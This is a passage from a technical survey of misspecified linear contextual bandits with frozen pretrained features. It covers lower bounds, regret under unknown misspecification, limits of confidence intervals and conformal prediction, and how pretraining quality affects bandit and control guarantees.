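observations, even without noise. With 512 features and ε = 0.01, the requirement depends very steeply on δ.

| Loss the learner must guarantee | Observations needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.3 million |
| 0.03 | 600 |
| 0.04 | 27 |

As d grows, this lower bound matches the positive result up to logarithmic factors, so √d is the right factor in the worst case, but the match is poor at realistic sizes. With 512 features, the design-based learner guarantees a loss of 0.66, while the needle construction only rules out losses below about 0.04, and neither theorem covers the range between. With 16 features, the lower bound is less than one observation, so it rules nothing out.

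Supervised learning avoids the problem because its goal is low average error on inputs like the training data. As Lattimore and colleagues note, its mean squared error is of order d/n + ε², with no d multiplying ε². In the needle problem with a million actions, a model that predicts 0 everywhere is right about all but one of them, so its average error is tiny even though it doesn't help find the reward.

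### How accurate is accurate enough?

Du and colleagues read their result as a warning about practice, because almost all feature maps are hard for their construction and features often come from the last layer of an over-parameterized network, which makes d large. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, accept the theorem but dispute what it implies about good features. They argue that since the hard features can be constructed without knowing the rewards, useless features can achieve an error of ε at that dimension. Adding random features also lowers ε, so a small ε is evidence of informative features only if d is also small.

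They turn this into two conditions, for a learner that must come within 1/4 of the best reward:

- The needle construction exists if ε√d ≥ √(8 log k).
- Every feature set is easy if ε√d ≤ 1/100, provided that θ* has length at most 1. A learner that always tests the action with the widest range of plausible rewards then needs at most 3d log(1 + 1/(dε²)) observations.

Accuracy therefore has to be judged against 1/√d, not against the size of the rewards. Van Roy and Dong chose 1/100 for simplicity, and the bound of Lattimore and colleagues relaxes it to about 0.09. The hard condition also loosens, because hiding a reward of 1/4 takes a quarter of the error needed to hide a reward of 1. The table applies both refinements to a million actions, where the hard case takes about 500,000 observations.

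| Features d | Always easy if ε is below | Observations then needed | Can be hard if ε is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.019 | 81 | 0.25 |
| 512 | 0.0038 | 3,765 | 0.12 |
| 4,096 | 0.0014 | 34,724 | 0.041 |

(With 16 features the last entry is simply the tolerance, since an error of 1/4 can hide a reward of 1/4 without any special construction.)

For the larger layers, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 30. With ε = 0.01, the running example is safe with 16 features but in the undecided range with 512.

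Van Roy and Dong's objection seems right, because training selects features for their relation to outcomes, which makes random vectors a poor model of a trained layer. But their argument doesn't show that trained features are safe in the undecided range. ε is also hard to measure because it depends on the worst input.

The thresholds also matter when choosing a layer. A wider layer usually has a smaller ε, but the product ε√d falls only if ε falls faster than 1/√d. If ε is 0.01 with 16 features, it would have to be below about 0.0018 with 512 for the product to fall. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) treats this as a model selection problem, in which increasing d reduces the error but amplifies it more. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) notes that a more complex model can therefore do worse even with unlimited data.

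*Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) studies learners that only have to identify good actions. Once the assumed bound on the misspecification passes a threshold, the theoretical minimum number of samples is the same as it would be without features. This threshold is at most the gap between the best and worst rewards.

### Why the loss never stops

The regret per round from statistical error shrinks as data accumulate, so its total grows only like √n, but misspecification can add the same amount of regret in every round. Suppose that in each new context two actions have identical features, but the reward for one is ε higher than the head predicts and the reward for the other is ε lower, with no pattern in which one is higher. Past rounds then give no information about the next one, so any learner picks the wrong action half of the time. Each wrong choice loses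 2ε, so the expected regret after n rounds is εn.

The needle construction adds the factor √d. Lattimore and colleagues prove that for some features, every learner has regret of at least

ε · min(n, (k − 1)/2) · √((d − 1)/(8 log k))

on some reward function. Until the learner finds the paying action, all its observations look the same and each round costs the full reward. With 512 features, ε = 0.01, 10,000 rounds and 20,001 actions, this comes to about 250.

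The formula takes a minimum because a learner with many more rounds than actions can ignore the features, estimate each action separately and stop losing. The linear term is unavoidable when there are too many actions to try or when contexts keep changing, as in the example with identical features, and these are the situations in which people want features.

Even then, the result describes the worst case. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) assumes that the model's error on each action is at most a fraction of the gap between that action's reward and the best action's. The model then has to be accurate near the optimum but can be crude elsewhere, and under some further conditions the regret term that grows linearly with the number of rounds T disappears. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) shows that for reward functions in a certain "robust" region, regret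 can stay of order d√T even when the linear model is badly wrong. Both conditions depend on the unknown rewards, so a user can't verify them from the features alone.

### Does extra structure remove the √d?

θ* may be sparse, meaning that only s of its d weights are nonzero, though the learner doesn't know which ones. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (Dong and Yang, 2023) shows that sparsity can remove the factor, but doing so takes a very large number of observations.

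Their method lists as candidates every set of s features combined with each choice of weights from a fine grid. It finds an action for which two candidates' predictions differ by more than 2.5ε, observes the reward, and discards at least one of the two. When no such action remains, every remaining candidate is within 4ε of the truth at all actions. The number of observations is of order (1/ε)ˢ times the number of ways to choose s features from d. A variant fits each set by least squares on a near-optimal design, which removes the factor (1/ε)ˢ but raises the error to about 3ε(1 + √(2s)).

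With s = 3, d = 512 and ε = 0.01, the variant reduces the prediction error from 0.33 to 0.10. But there are 22 million ways to choose three features from 512, so it may need about 400 million observations, compared with 3,765 for the method that ignores sparsity. The variant helps only if there are more than about 400 million actions, because a learner with noiseless observations could otherwise try every action once.

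Some of this loss is unavoidable. Dong and Yang build a sparse version of the needle problem in which reaching an error Δ takes a number of observations exponential in sε/Δ, unless Δ is very large. For example, reaching an error of ε√s takes a number of observations exponential in √s.

They also claim that, under some conditions, an error of order sε is possible with a number of observations polynomial in s and 1/ε. Their proof of this seems to have a gap. It compresses the d features into p random combinations, with p of order log(k)/v², which changes the predicted rewards by up to 2v. The fit then multiplies both this change and ε by about √p, but the proof applies that factor only to ε. The missing term is of order √(log k), which is larger than the whole range of rewards. The underlying theorem does not use sparsity, so it would also contradict the needle construction.

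A more promising approach is to use the geometry of the features. Maran and Szepesvári study the Lebesgue constant, the largest factor by which a fitting procedure can magnify a bounded error. For kernel regression with bounded basis functions, this constant is at most the square root of the effective dimension, which corresponds to √d here. For sine and cosine features on an interval, it grows only logarithmically, provided the kernel gives less weight to higher frequencies. They also reduce the misspecification term in the regret to order nε, up to logarithmic factors, in the online setting under assumptions about small regions of the input space.

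The last layer of a network need not have such a structure, but a user with frozen features can compute the corresponding factor for the data at hand by evaluating the sum Σ|φᵀV⁻¹φ_s| from the derivation at the input of interest. If the past feature vectors point in random directions, the sum is about 0.8√d, so the general bound is nearly tight. The sum is at most 1 if the data consist of repeated observations of the same input. Rewards are not needed to compute it, but a value for ε is needed to turn it into an error bar.

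## What can be promised when nobody knows how wrong the features are?

Users rarely know ε, because it depends on the worst input, and most inputs never occur in the data. A learning algorithm can still have a regret guarantee nearly as good as if ε were known. But a confidence set that reliably contains the truth must allow for errors that the data can't reveal, so it can be narrow only if someone supplies a bound on ε.

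### Low regret without knowing ε

The repaired optimistic learner from the previous section works well only if someone chooses a good value for ε beforehand. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by running several learners, each tuned to a different guess at ε, and using the rewards to choose among them.

Their bound uses a milder measure of error. If round t offers actions with features φ_t(a) and expected rewards f_t(a), the average misspecification is the smallest value that any head θ achieves for

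ε_T = √((1/T) Σ_t max_a (θᵀφ_t(a) − f_t(a))²).

ε_T uses the error on the worst action in each round but averages over rounds, and it counts only contexts that occur. If the head is off by 0.01 in 9,999 rounds and by 0.5 in one, the uniform ε can be close to 0.5, but ε_T is at most 0.011.

Each base learner predicts rewards with an online regression, then draws an action at random, favouring actions with high predictions. In the simplest version, with K separate actions, an action whose prediction is g below the best gets probability 1/(K + γg), and the best action gets the rest. With K = 4 and γ = 100, an action 0.1 below the best gets 7% and an action 0.5 below gets 2%. For linear heads, Foster and colleagues replace this rule with an optimisation that keeps the features of the sampled actions spread out, so the bound depends on d rather than K.

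The right value of γ depends on the misspecification. Up to constants, the expected regret is at most

dT/γ + γ(R + ε_T²T) + ε_T·T,

where R is the regression's excess squared error, of order d log T. The first term is the cost of exploring and the second is the cost of trusting wrong predictions. The best γ is roughly the smaller of √d/ε_T and √(dT/R). A learner that uses a guess ε′ instead of ε_T pays about (ε′/ε_T + ε_T/ε′)√d·ε_T·T for misspecification, so a guess that is off by a factor of e = 2.72 costs only 1.5 times as much as the right one. About log T guesses are therefore enough. For 10,000 rounds this means nine learners, with guesses from 0.37 down to 0.0001.

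In every round, a master algorithm draws one of these learners at random, and that learner picks the action and receives the reward. The master gives higher probability to learners that earn more. But a learner that is rarely picked gets little data and may do badly for that reason alone. If its probability falls to 1/ρ, the statistical part of its regret bound grows by a factor of √ρ. Foster and colleagues use a master whose own regret bound contains a negative term that cancels this increase. Making the terms cancel requires knowing d and T but not ε, because the misspecification part of the learner's bound doesn't grow with ρ.

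The resulting expected regret is of order

d√T log T + ε_T√d·T

for any sequence of contexts that doesn't react to the learner's choices. Apart from logarithms, this matches the best bound for known ε.

The user still doesn't know how large the regret was. With 16 features and a million rounds, the misspecification term is 40,000 if ε_T is 0.01 and 400,000 if it is 0.1, ignoring constants. The master can't distinguish these cases because it compares the learners only with each other, not with the best possible policy. Foster and colleagues note that it seems impossible to estimate either the uniform or the average misspecification without knowing the true expected rewards.

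*Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Vial, Parulekar and colleagues, 2021) gives a more intuitive method for contextual bandits. Takemura and colleagues had already proved that an older algorithm, SupLinUCB, works when ε is unknown, and the new method helps explain why. In each round, the learner passes the available actions through a series of filters with tolerances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If any remaining action's uncertainty exceeds the filter's tolerance, the learner takes the most uncertain action and stores the result for that filter. Otherwise it drops the actions that look worse than the best by more than about the tolerance, and passes the rest to the next filter.

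While the tolerance is well above ε, the predictions are accurate enough to filter actions safely. Below ε, the learner explores for longer than it should, but the earlier filters have left only actions of nearly equal value. At tolerance h, it explores for about 1/h² rounds and loses about h in each, for a total loss of about 1/h. If the smallest tolerance is about 1/√T, the loss from the extra exploration is at most about √T, ignoring d and constants.

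### Random contexts, correlated contexts and routing

The bound of Foster and colleagues holds on average over runs, so a single run can do much worse. Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2022), in *Contexts can be Cheap*, prove a bound that holds with probability 1 − 1/T if the contexts are independent draws from one distribution. They treat rules as actions. Each head θ defines a rule, which takes the action with the highest predicted reward under θ in every context. If g(θ) is the average feature vector of the actions this rule takes, the rule's average reward is θ*ᵀg(θ). The rules therefore form a fixed list of actions with a linear reward, and the learner can eliminate bad rules in phases, as in the method of Lattimore and colleagues.

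The learner has to estimate g(θ) from the contexts it has seen, which adds a misspecification of its own. But this part shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds, and the learner can bound it because it comes only from sampling. The regret for unknown ε is of order

d√(T log T) + ε√d·T log T,

and the final log T disappears if ε is known. With 16 features and a million rounds, this is lower than the bound of Foster and colleagues only if ε is below about 0.003, again ignoring constants and treating the two measures of misspecification as equal.

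*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* extends the result to contexts that depend on the previous context. The learner waits on the order of log T/(1 − β) rounds before using each reward, where β is the factor by which an old context's influence shrinks each round. After that delay, the current context depends very little on the starting one, and the same bound holds if β is not too close to 1.

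The experiment in that work used frozen features and measured how wrong they were. The learner tracked a vehicle by activating one to three of nine microphones at a time, which gave it 129 actions. The reward depended on how close the active microphones were to the vehicle and could not exceed 1.65. A trained network supplied 24 features, the team added a constant, and ridge regression fitted the head. The vehicle carried a GPS transmitter, so the team could compute the true reward of every action and compare it with the head's prediction. The error was at most 0.125 in 99% of cases, and the largest error was 0.316.

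With 25 features, the worst-case factor √d turns 0.316 into 1.58, nearly the largest possible reward. Yet the learner eventually had lower regret than a standard optimistic one. The experiment used an optimistic method because elimination took too much computation, so it didn't test the guarantee. The result still suggests that the worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic for trained features.

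Another way to remove ε from a regret bound is to compare the learner with a weaker benchmark. *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2026) studies a search system that sends each query to one of M embedding models, networks that match queries to products by comparing vectors. The system sees only the reward for the product that the chosen model recommends. The true reward is linear up to a fixed, unknown ε, but the regret bound, of order s√(MT log d_q), does not contain ε. The query vector has d_q entries, and s is the small number of dimensions in which the models compare queries and products.

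The bound has no ε because it measures regret against the best policy that scores models by a quadratic function of the query. That policy can still be worse than ideal routing, partly because of ε. On 97,345 Amazon queries with eight models, the best quadratic policy lost 0.011 per query compared with picking the best model for each query, while the best linear policy lost 0.030 and the best single model lost 0.035. A quadratic policy has about 2.4 million free weights here, so it may do worse on new queries. The bound also covers only a linearised form of regret, and Dai and colleagues leave the exact form open.

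### Two truths behind the same data

Suppose the editor from the reading-time example has 10,000 records, half for very short articles and half for very long ones. The features are a constant 1 and the article's length u, scaled so that u is 0 for the short articles and 1 for the long ones. The noise level is one minute. The editor wants to know the average reading time for a medium-length article, with u = 0.5, and two truths are possible.

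| | u = 0 | u = 0.5 | u = 1 | Misspecification ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth A | 2 min | 3 min | 4 min | 0 |
| Truth B | 2 min | 1 min | 4 min | 1 min |

The linear head is exact under truth A. Under truth B, where readers give up early on medium-length articles, the best head is 1 + 2u, which is off by one minute at all three lengths.

The fitted line predicts 3 minutes at u = 0.5, with a standard 95% interval of about ±0.02. Under truth B, the prediction is off by two minutes. The editor can't detect this error because no record has u = 0.5, so the records have the same distribution under both truths. The same is true of anything the editor computes from them, including any estimate of ε.

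This also limits every other interval. If a procedure has 95% coverage under both truths, its interval contains 3 at least 95% of the time and 1 at least 95% of the time, so it contains both at least 90% of the time. When it contains both, it is at least two minutes wide, or 50 times as wide as the standard interval. This holds even if truth A is correct and the features are perfect.

If the editor assumes that the truth at u = 0.5 is within c of the line, the interval must usually be at least 2c wide, by the same argument. This minimum width comes from the assumption, so more records of short and long articles don't reduce it. But 100 records of medium-length articles would give an interval of ±0.2 minutes without using the features, so testing directly is a good option when only a few inputs matter.

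### Why a good fit does not earn a narrow interval

Real data rarely have such a clean gap, but noise has a similar effect. Statisticians studied this problem for curves, whose unknown roughness corresponds to ε. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) explains that choosing a good interval is fairly straightforward if the smoothness is known. It is harder to determine whether an interval can be valid for rough curves and still become narrow when the curve is smooth.

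Low's *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* (1997) showed that, for estimating a density at one point, intervals whose width responds to the data do no better than intervals of fixed width. Genovese and Wasserman extended this result to regression in *Adaptive Confidence Bands*. They call the widths used in practice "essentially arbitrary" because the width has to come from assumptions that people hold loosely and can't easily check.

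In the running example, noise can hide an error in the linear prediction. Dividing the inputs into 1,000 regions puts ten of the 10,000 records in each. If the truth exceeds the linear prediction by 0.03 in one region, the average residual there rises by 0.03. But with noise of 0.1, that average has a standard error of 0.1/√10 = 0.032, so the rise would be hard to distinguish from noise. An interval that is valid for all such truths has to be wide enough to allow for this error in every region, even if no region has one.

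Narrow intervals become possible again if we assume that the true curve is not a rough one lying too close to the smooth ones. *Adaptive confidence bands in the nonparametric fixed design regression model* (2012) shows that this assumption is necessary. The excluded zone must be about as wide as the error in estimating a rough curve, and excluding it is enough for valid adaptive bands to exist. *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (2012) proves similar results for a grid of smoothness levels.

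For frozen features, the analogous assumption is that the head has either no error or an error large enough to notice. That seems hard to defend, since training tends to remove the noticeable errors and leave the small ones.

### What the usual checks measure

The most common check compares predictions with outcomes on held-out records. The mean squared residual estimates the noise variance plus the average squared error of the predictions. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and the head is off by 0.01 everywhere, these two terms are 0.01 and 0.0001. With 2,000 held-out records and Gaussian noise, the standard error of the mean is about 0.0003, so the check can't reliably detect the misfit. Detecting it at two standard errors takes about 80,000 records, even if the user knows the noise variance exactly. If the user doesn't know it, the data must include repeated inputs to separate noise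 from misfit.

Held-out residuals can still give an upper bound on the average error. In this example, 2,000 records would typically be enough to bound the average squared error at about 0.0006, or 0.025 as a root mean square. But this does little to limit the worst error, because a share p of inputs could have errors as large as √(0.0006/p), which is 0.77 for one input in a thousand. In a bandit, the residuals also cover only the actions the learner took.

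Goodness-of-fit tests check the residuals for patterns. For example, the user can test the average residual in each of the 1,000 regions. Keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5% requires a threshold of about 4.1 standard errors, or 0.13, so a bump of 0.1 in one region passes the test about 80% of the time. If the user reports the standard interval after a pass, which is about ±0.008 with 16 features, it will miss the truth in that region. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the truth there at most about 20% of the time. Testing for one specific pattern, such as a missing squared feature, has more power against that pattern but can miss others entirely.

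A bootstrap draws records at random with replacement, refits the head and repeats this many times. The spread of the predictions shows how much the fit would change with another sample. The misspecification is nearly the same in every resample, so it doesn't add to the spread. In the article-length example, the spread at u = 0.5 is about 0.01 minutes, although the error under truth B is two minutes.

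Some users retrain the whole network on each resample to estimate the error in the features as well. Disagreement between the networks is a useful warning, but agreement isn't strong evidence of accuracy, because the networks share an architecture and gaps in the data.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction gives intervals with guaranteed coverage for any features, however bad. To do so, it predicts the outcome itself, including the noise, instead of the expected outcome. It works as follows:

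1. Train the network and fit the head on one part of the records, then freeze both.
2. Take n further records, the calibration set, and compute the score |outcome − prediction| for each.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For n = 999 and α = 0.05, this is the 950th.
4. For a new input, report the prediction ± q.

The guarantee requires the calibration records and the new record to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it is one of the 950 smallest with 95% probability. Ties can only raise the coverage. Bad features make the scores larger and the interval wider, but the argument about ranks still holds.

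The 95% coverage is an average over calibration sets. For any one set of 999 records, coverage on new inputs typically lies between 93.6% and 96.4%.

The interval includes noise, so it stays wide even with perfect features and unlimited data. With Gaussian noise of 0.1 it can't shrink below about ±0.2, while the ellipsoid's interval for the expected reward was ±0.08 with 16 features and 10,000 records. The user also can't convert the wider interval into a narrow one for the expected reward without further assumptions. Suppose the outcome is whether a reader clicks, and no reader appears twice. If every reader clicks with probability 0.5, the records are indistinguishable from those in a world where a random half of readers always click and the rest never do. An interval for a new reader's click probability with 95% coverage in both worlds must contain both 0 and 1 at least 90% of the time.

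The coverage is also an average over inputs. Suppose that 4% of the calibration records are essays, and the head overrates essays by 0.5 but is right about everything else. With noise of 0.1, q is about 0.26. The interval then covers 99% of outcomes for other articles but fewer than 1% for essays, which averages to 95%. This average changes if the share of essays changes.

| Share of essays among new inputs | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
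|---|---|
| 4%, as in the calibration set | 95% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 100% | under 1% |

A learner that acts on its predictions can cause this shift by itself, because it recommends actions whose value the head overestimates. The interval then fails on those actions.

The user can calibrate essays separately, which takes at least 19 essay records for a 95% interval. This protects only the groups that someone thought to separate. If a policy change is planned, the user can instead weight each calibration record by the probability of its action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This works if the distribution of contexts stays the same and the old policy had some chance of taking each action that the new one takes. After a switch to essays only, about 40 of the 999 calibration records would still count.

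Neither repair is enough when the policy keeps changing in response to outcomes, because the records are then no longer exchangeable and fixed weights don't restore the guarantee. Online versions, used in control, widen the interval after a miss and narrow it after a success. This controls the long-run miss rate but doesn't guarantee that the next interval will contain the outcome.

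## What does pretraining have to deliver for frozen features to help?

Frozen features usually come from a network trained on a different task. They reduce the data needed for the new task, because the learner fits only d weights, but they also introduce an error that more data can't remove. Pretraining helps as long as this error is smaller than the one the learner would make by fitting the features as well as the weights. That comparison changes as data accumulate, so features that are a good choice with a thousand observations can be a bad one with a million.

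### A pretrained network as a first guess

Terekhov (2025), in *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, treats the pretrained weights as a guess at the right ones. The thesis assumes that the true expected reward is exactly θ*ᵀφ*(x), where φ* has the same architecture as the pretrained feature map φ₀ but unknown weights. The quality of the pretraining is then

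ε₀ = √E[(θ*ᵀ(φ₀(x) − φ*(x)))²],

where the average runs over random contexts and random actions.

Unlike the uniform misspecification ε, this measure changes little when a few inputs are unusual. It also counts only the differences between the two feature maps that affect the output of the head θ*, so even a large error in a feature with zero weight doesn't increase it. The best head on φ₀ has a root-mean-square error of at most ε₀, and may do much better because a new head can compensate for some of the differences.

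The algorithm, Explore Twice then Commit (E2TC), has three stages:

1. For T₁ rounds, the learner takes random actions and fits a head on φ₀ by ridge regression.
2. For another T₂ rounds, it takes random actions and adjusts all the weights, including those of the feature map, by stochastic gradient descent.
3. For the remaining rounds, it takes the action with the highest prediction.

Setting T₂ = 0 keeps the features frozen. Random exploration wastes rounds, but it produces independent data, so it is much easier to analyze than an optimistic learner.

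### How small does ε₀ have to be?

For frozen features, K actions and T rounds, Terekhov proves two regret bounds. Up to constants, and logarithms in the second, they are

ε₀√d·KT + (KT)^(4/5) and ε₀√d·KT + d^(1/3)(KT)^(2/3).

The difference comes from the ridge penalty λ, which grows like √T₁ in the first case and like log T₁ in the second. With few actions, the first bound is better until T reaches about d^(5/2), which is 1,024 rounds for 16 features and 5.9 million for 512. Both bounds grow faster than the usual √T because the learner explores at random and then stops exploring.

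Whether the pretraining was good enough depends on the linear term. With 128 features and five actions, and ignoring the constant, this term exceeds the largest possible loss unless ε₀ is below 1/(5√128) = 0.018. That is hard to achieve with features from another task, but a closer look at the proof suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary.

The factor K comes from converting prediction error into regret. In the third stage, the learner loses at most its error on the best action plus its error on the action it takes. Terekhov bounds this by the sum of the errors on all K actions, which is on average at most K times the root-mean-square error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a factor of √(2K), which is smaller than K when there are more than two actions.

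The factor √d is also avoidable in many cases. The data come from random actions, so least squares approaches the head with the smallest average squared error, and that error is at most ε₀. In the thesis, √d is an upper bound on a sum over directions in feature space, and a direction counts fully only if the penalty outweighs the data there. If the features vary in every direction and the penalty grows slowly, the sum shrinks toward zero. The limit of the loss per round is then at most √(2K)·ε₀. For five actions and ε₀ = 0.01, this bound is 0.03, compared with 0.57 from the original term.

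The bound is consistent with the needle problem, where a head that predicts 0 everywhere has a root-mean-square error of 1/√K. Multiplying that error by √(2K) gives 1.41, so the bound is vacuous there. Average accuracy is enough only when there are few actions.

Terekhov also derives regret that grows more slowly than T with frozen features, but the result can't hold in general. It requires the features' average squared projection onto every direction to be above some positive minimum. A pretrained layer with a single feature that equals 1 for every input meets this condition. The head then predicts the same reward for every action, so the learner never finds out which action is best, and its regret can grow in proportion to T. The derivation seems to drop a term of order ε₀·KT that appears in its earlier steps.

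### What unfreezing the features gains

The second stage of E2TC can remove the linear term altogether. The condition is

2dε₀² + r² < c²,

where r is the distance between the pretrained and the true weights of the feature map, and c is the radius of a region around the true weights in which the expected loss is convex. If it holds, ridge regression puts the head inside this region, and gradient descent with small enough steps stays there with high probability. The regret is then of order (KT)^(4/5) up to logarithms, as long as K is at most about T^(1/5) and d at most about T^(2/5).

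This condition gives "good enough pretraining" a precise meaning, but nobody can check it, since c and the true weights are unknown. It can't hold for networks with rectified linear units. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every prediction unchanged, so the best weights form a curve, and a convex loss can't have a curved set of minimisers. Terekhov acknowledges that local convexity is the wrong framework for over-parameterised networks and proposes a weaker condition for future work.

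The experiments are more informative about practice. Terekhov trained a network with 128 features to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4, reaching about 99.2% accuracy. A bandit learner then used the network on the digits 5 to 9, choosing one of five labels for each image and receiving a reward of 1 for a correct choice. A learner that kept the features frozen and updated only the head was correct about 65% of the time by the end of the run, compared with 20% for guessing.

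Learners that updated the whole network did clearly better, even when they started from random weights, and starting from the pretrained weights was consistently better still. A fully trained network classifies over 99% of these images correctly, so unfreezing could gain at most about 34 percentage points over the frozen features. The features may not account for all of this gap, because the frozen learner fitted its head by gradient steps from a random start, which is slower than ridge regression. E2TC did not beat the simple learners, which always took the action with the highest prediction. Terekhov points out that such learners often do well when the contexts vary enough to make them try every action anyway.

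In ordinary training, the features collapsed onto a few directions, and four of them carried 90% of the total squared size. To get features that transfer at all, Terekhov added two penalties. One pushed the features of different inputs toward right angles, which raised the number of directions carrying 90% from four to 18. The other made the features retain enough information to reconstruct the image. However, spreading the features over more directions also raises the effective dimension and therefore the radius of a confidence set.

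In a second experiment, Terekhov predicted experts' ratings of Portuguese wines from 11 chemical measurements. He pretrained on one colour and continued on the other, using 4,898 white wines and 1,599 red ones (the thesis is inconsistent about which came first). After training on the full data set, all methods had roughly the same test error, and a standard kernel method without any network matched them. Pretraining only reduced the number of samples needed to reach that error. Every version adjusted the whole network in the end, so the experiment tests pretraining but not freezing.

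### Learning features from many tasks

A single pretraining task may not require all the features that a later task needs. One remedy is to train a shared feature map on many related tasks, each with its own head. The theory is simplest when the feature map is linear. A shared matrix then turns each input, a vector of D numbers, into k features, and each task weights them differently.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, study this case with M source tasks of n records each and a new task with n₀ records. If the source tasks are diverse enough, the mean squared error on the new task is of order

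σ²(Dk/(nM) + k/n₀).

The first term is the error from estimating the Dk entries of the shared matrix, which is done with all nM source records. The second is the error from fitting k weights to the new task. Learning the new task from scratch gives an error of order σ²D/n₀.

Suppose D = 512, k = 16 and σ = 0.1, and there are 100 source tasks with 1,000 records each. Ignoring constants, the root-mean-square errors are as follows.

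| Records on the new task | With pretrained features | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.040 | no unique fit |
| 2,000 | 0.030 | 0.051 |
| 6,000 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 50,000 | 0.029 | 0.010 |

With 200 records, a learner using the pretrained features gets an error that would take about 3,200 records to reach from scratch. But its error never falls below 0.029, because the shared matrix is only an estimate. Beyond about 6,000 records, learning from scratch would be more accurate. With ten times as many source tasks, that threshold would rise to about 60,000 records.

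Task diversity means that the source tasks together use every feature that a new task might need. If all source tasks depend only on the first of two features, no amount of source data reveals the second. Let ν be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of wwᵀ over the source heads w. Let A be the average outer product of the errors left by the best linear fit of the true features from the learned ones. A task with head w has a mean squared error of wᵀAw. Averaged over the source tasks, this error is at least ν times the sum of A's eigenvalues. That sum is an upper bound on the error of any new task whose head has length 1, so the new task's error is at most 1/ν times the average source error.

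If source heads of length 1 spread evenly over 16 directions, ν is 1/16, and a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the source tasks implies an error of at most 0.04 on a new task. If one direction has only a thousandth of the total squared weight, the limit rises to 0.32. Good average performance in pretraining is therefore weak evidence that the features will work on a new task, unless the source tasks were varied. This calculation assumes that the new task's inputs come from the same distribution as the source tasks' inputs, and it limits only the average error, not the worst-case ε that most bandit guarantees use.

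*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) extends the idea to nonlinear features. The amount of source data needed grows with the complexity of the class of feature maps plus M times the complexity of a single head, while the new task needs data only in proportion to the complexity of a single head. The paper's definition of diversity uses a similar factor ν, which is hard to compute for a neural network.

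These results cover prediction from given data. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL*, study exploration, with M bandits running at the same time. Their learner doesn't freeze anything. It keeps one joint confidence set for the shared matrix and all the heads, and acts optimistically within it. Up to logarithms, the total regret over T rounds is

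M√(DkT) + D√(kMT),

compared with MD√T for separate learners, and no method can do much better when D > M. With D = 512, k = 16, M = 100 and a million rounds, this comes to about 295,000 per task, against 512,000 for separate learners. A learner that knew the right 16 features from the start would have a bound of 16,000, so most of the remaining regret is the price of finding the features. With these values of D and k, the joint bound is better only if there are at least 24 tasks.

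If the shared features are off by up to ζ, Hu and colleagues' bound rises by √D·ζT per task. At ζ = 0.01, this adds 226,000 after a million rounds, which eliminates the joint bound's advantage over learning each task separately. After 10,000 rounds it adds only 2,300, and the joint bound is still 38% lower than the bound for separate learning.

### An early advantage in control

The same pattern appears when a learner has to control a system while identifying it. In linear-quadratic control, the next state is Ax + Bu plus noise, where x is the current state and u is the control input, and the cost is quadratic in both. The learner doesn't know the matrices A and B. Regret is its total cost minus the expected cost of the best controller.

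Lee, Rantzer and Matni (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification*, assume that pretraining supplies a short list of basis matrices. The learner uses least squares to estimate only the weights in their sum, then uses the controller that would be optimal if the estimate were exact. It repeats this over periods that double in length. If the state or the controller grows too large, the learner returns permanently to a safe initial controller, which the user must provide.

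Their measure of misspecification, δ, is the sine of the largest angle between the space that the pretrained matrices span and the space of the true ones. It is 0 for a perfect basis and at most 1. Two cases arise:

- In the easy case, the noise that acts on the system anyway reveals all the weights. The regret is then of order log²T + δ²T.
- In the hard case, the learner has to add random inputs to identify the weights, and it can never stop doing so if the basis is wrong. The regret is then of order √(pmT)·log T + √δ·T, plus a smaller term, where p is the number of basis matrices and m the number of control inputs.

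Lee and colleagues summarise the linear term as growing with δT, but √δ and δ² differ greatly. At δ = 0.05, √δ is 0.22 and δ² is 0.0025. The δ² term arises because a small error in the estimated system raises the control cost only in proportion to the square of that error.

Without prior knowledge, the best possible regret grows like √T. In the easy case, where the system reveals its parameters without deliberate exploration, δ²T reaches √T after about 1/δ⁴ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Improving the basis enough to halve δ therefore makes the advantage last 16 times as long in the easy case, but only twice as long in the hard case.

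The simulations use a linearised model of a cart balancing a pole, in which A and B together have 20 entries but depend on only five weights. In the easy case, the team perturbed the true basis to give δ = 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Each time, the regret started far below that of learning from scratch but eventually exceeded it. In the hard case, the regret quickly exceeded that of learning from scratch when δ was 0.05, but stayed below it throughout the simulation when δ was smaller.

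For a more realistic test, the team learned the basis from five other cart-pole systems with different masses and pole lengths, using 1,200 steps from each. The learned basis had δ = 0.204. Again the regret was much lower at first and higher in the long run. These trends match the theory, but the theorems don't guarantee them, because none of these simulations meets the conditions on δ and on the length of the first period, which Lee and colleagues call "quite stringent".

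The obvious fix is to estimate A and B from scratch in parallel and switch to that estimate once its confidence set is smaller than the basis's error. The paper suggests this for future work. It would require a known bound on δ, the same number that was missing in the previous section.

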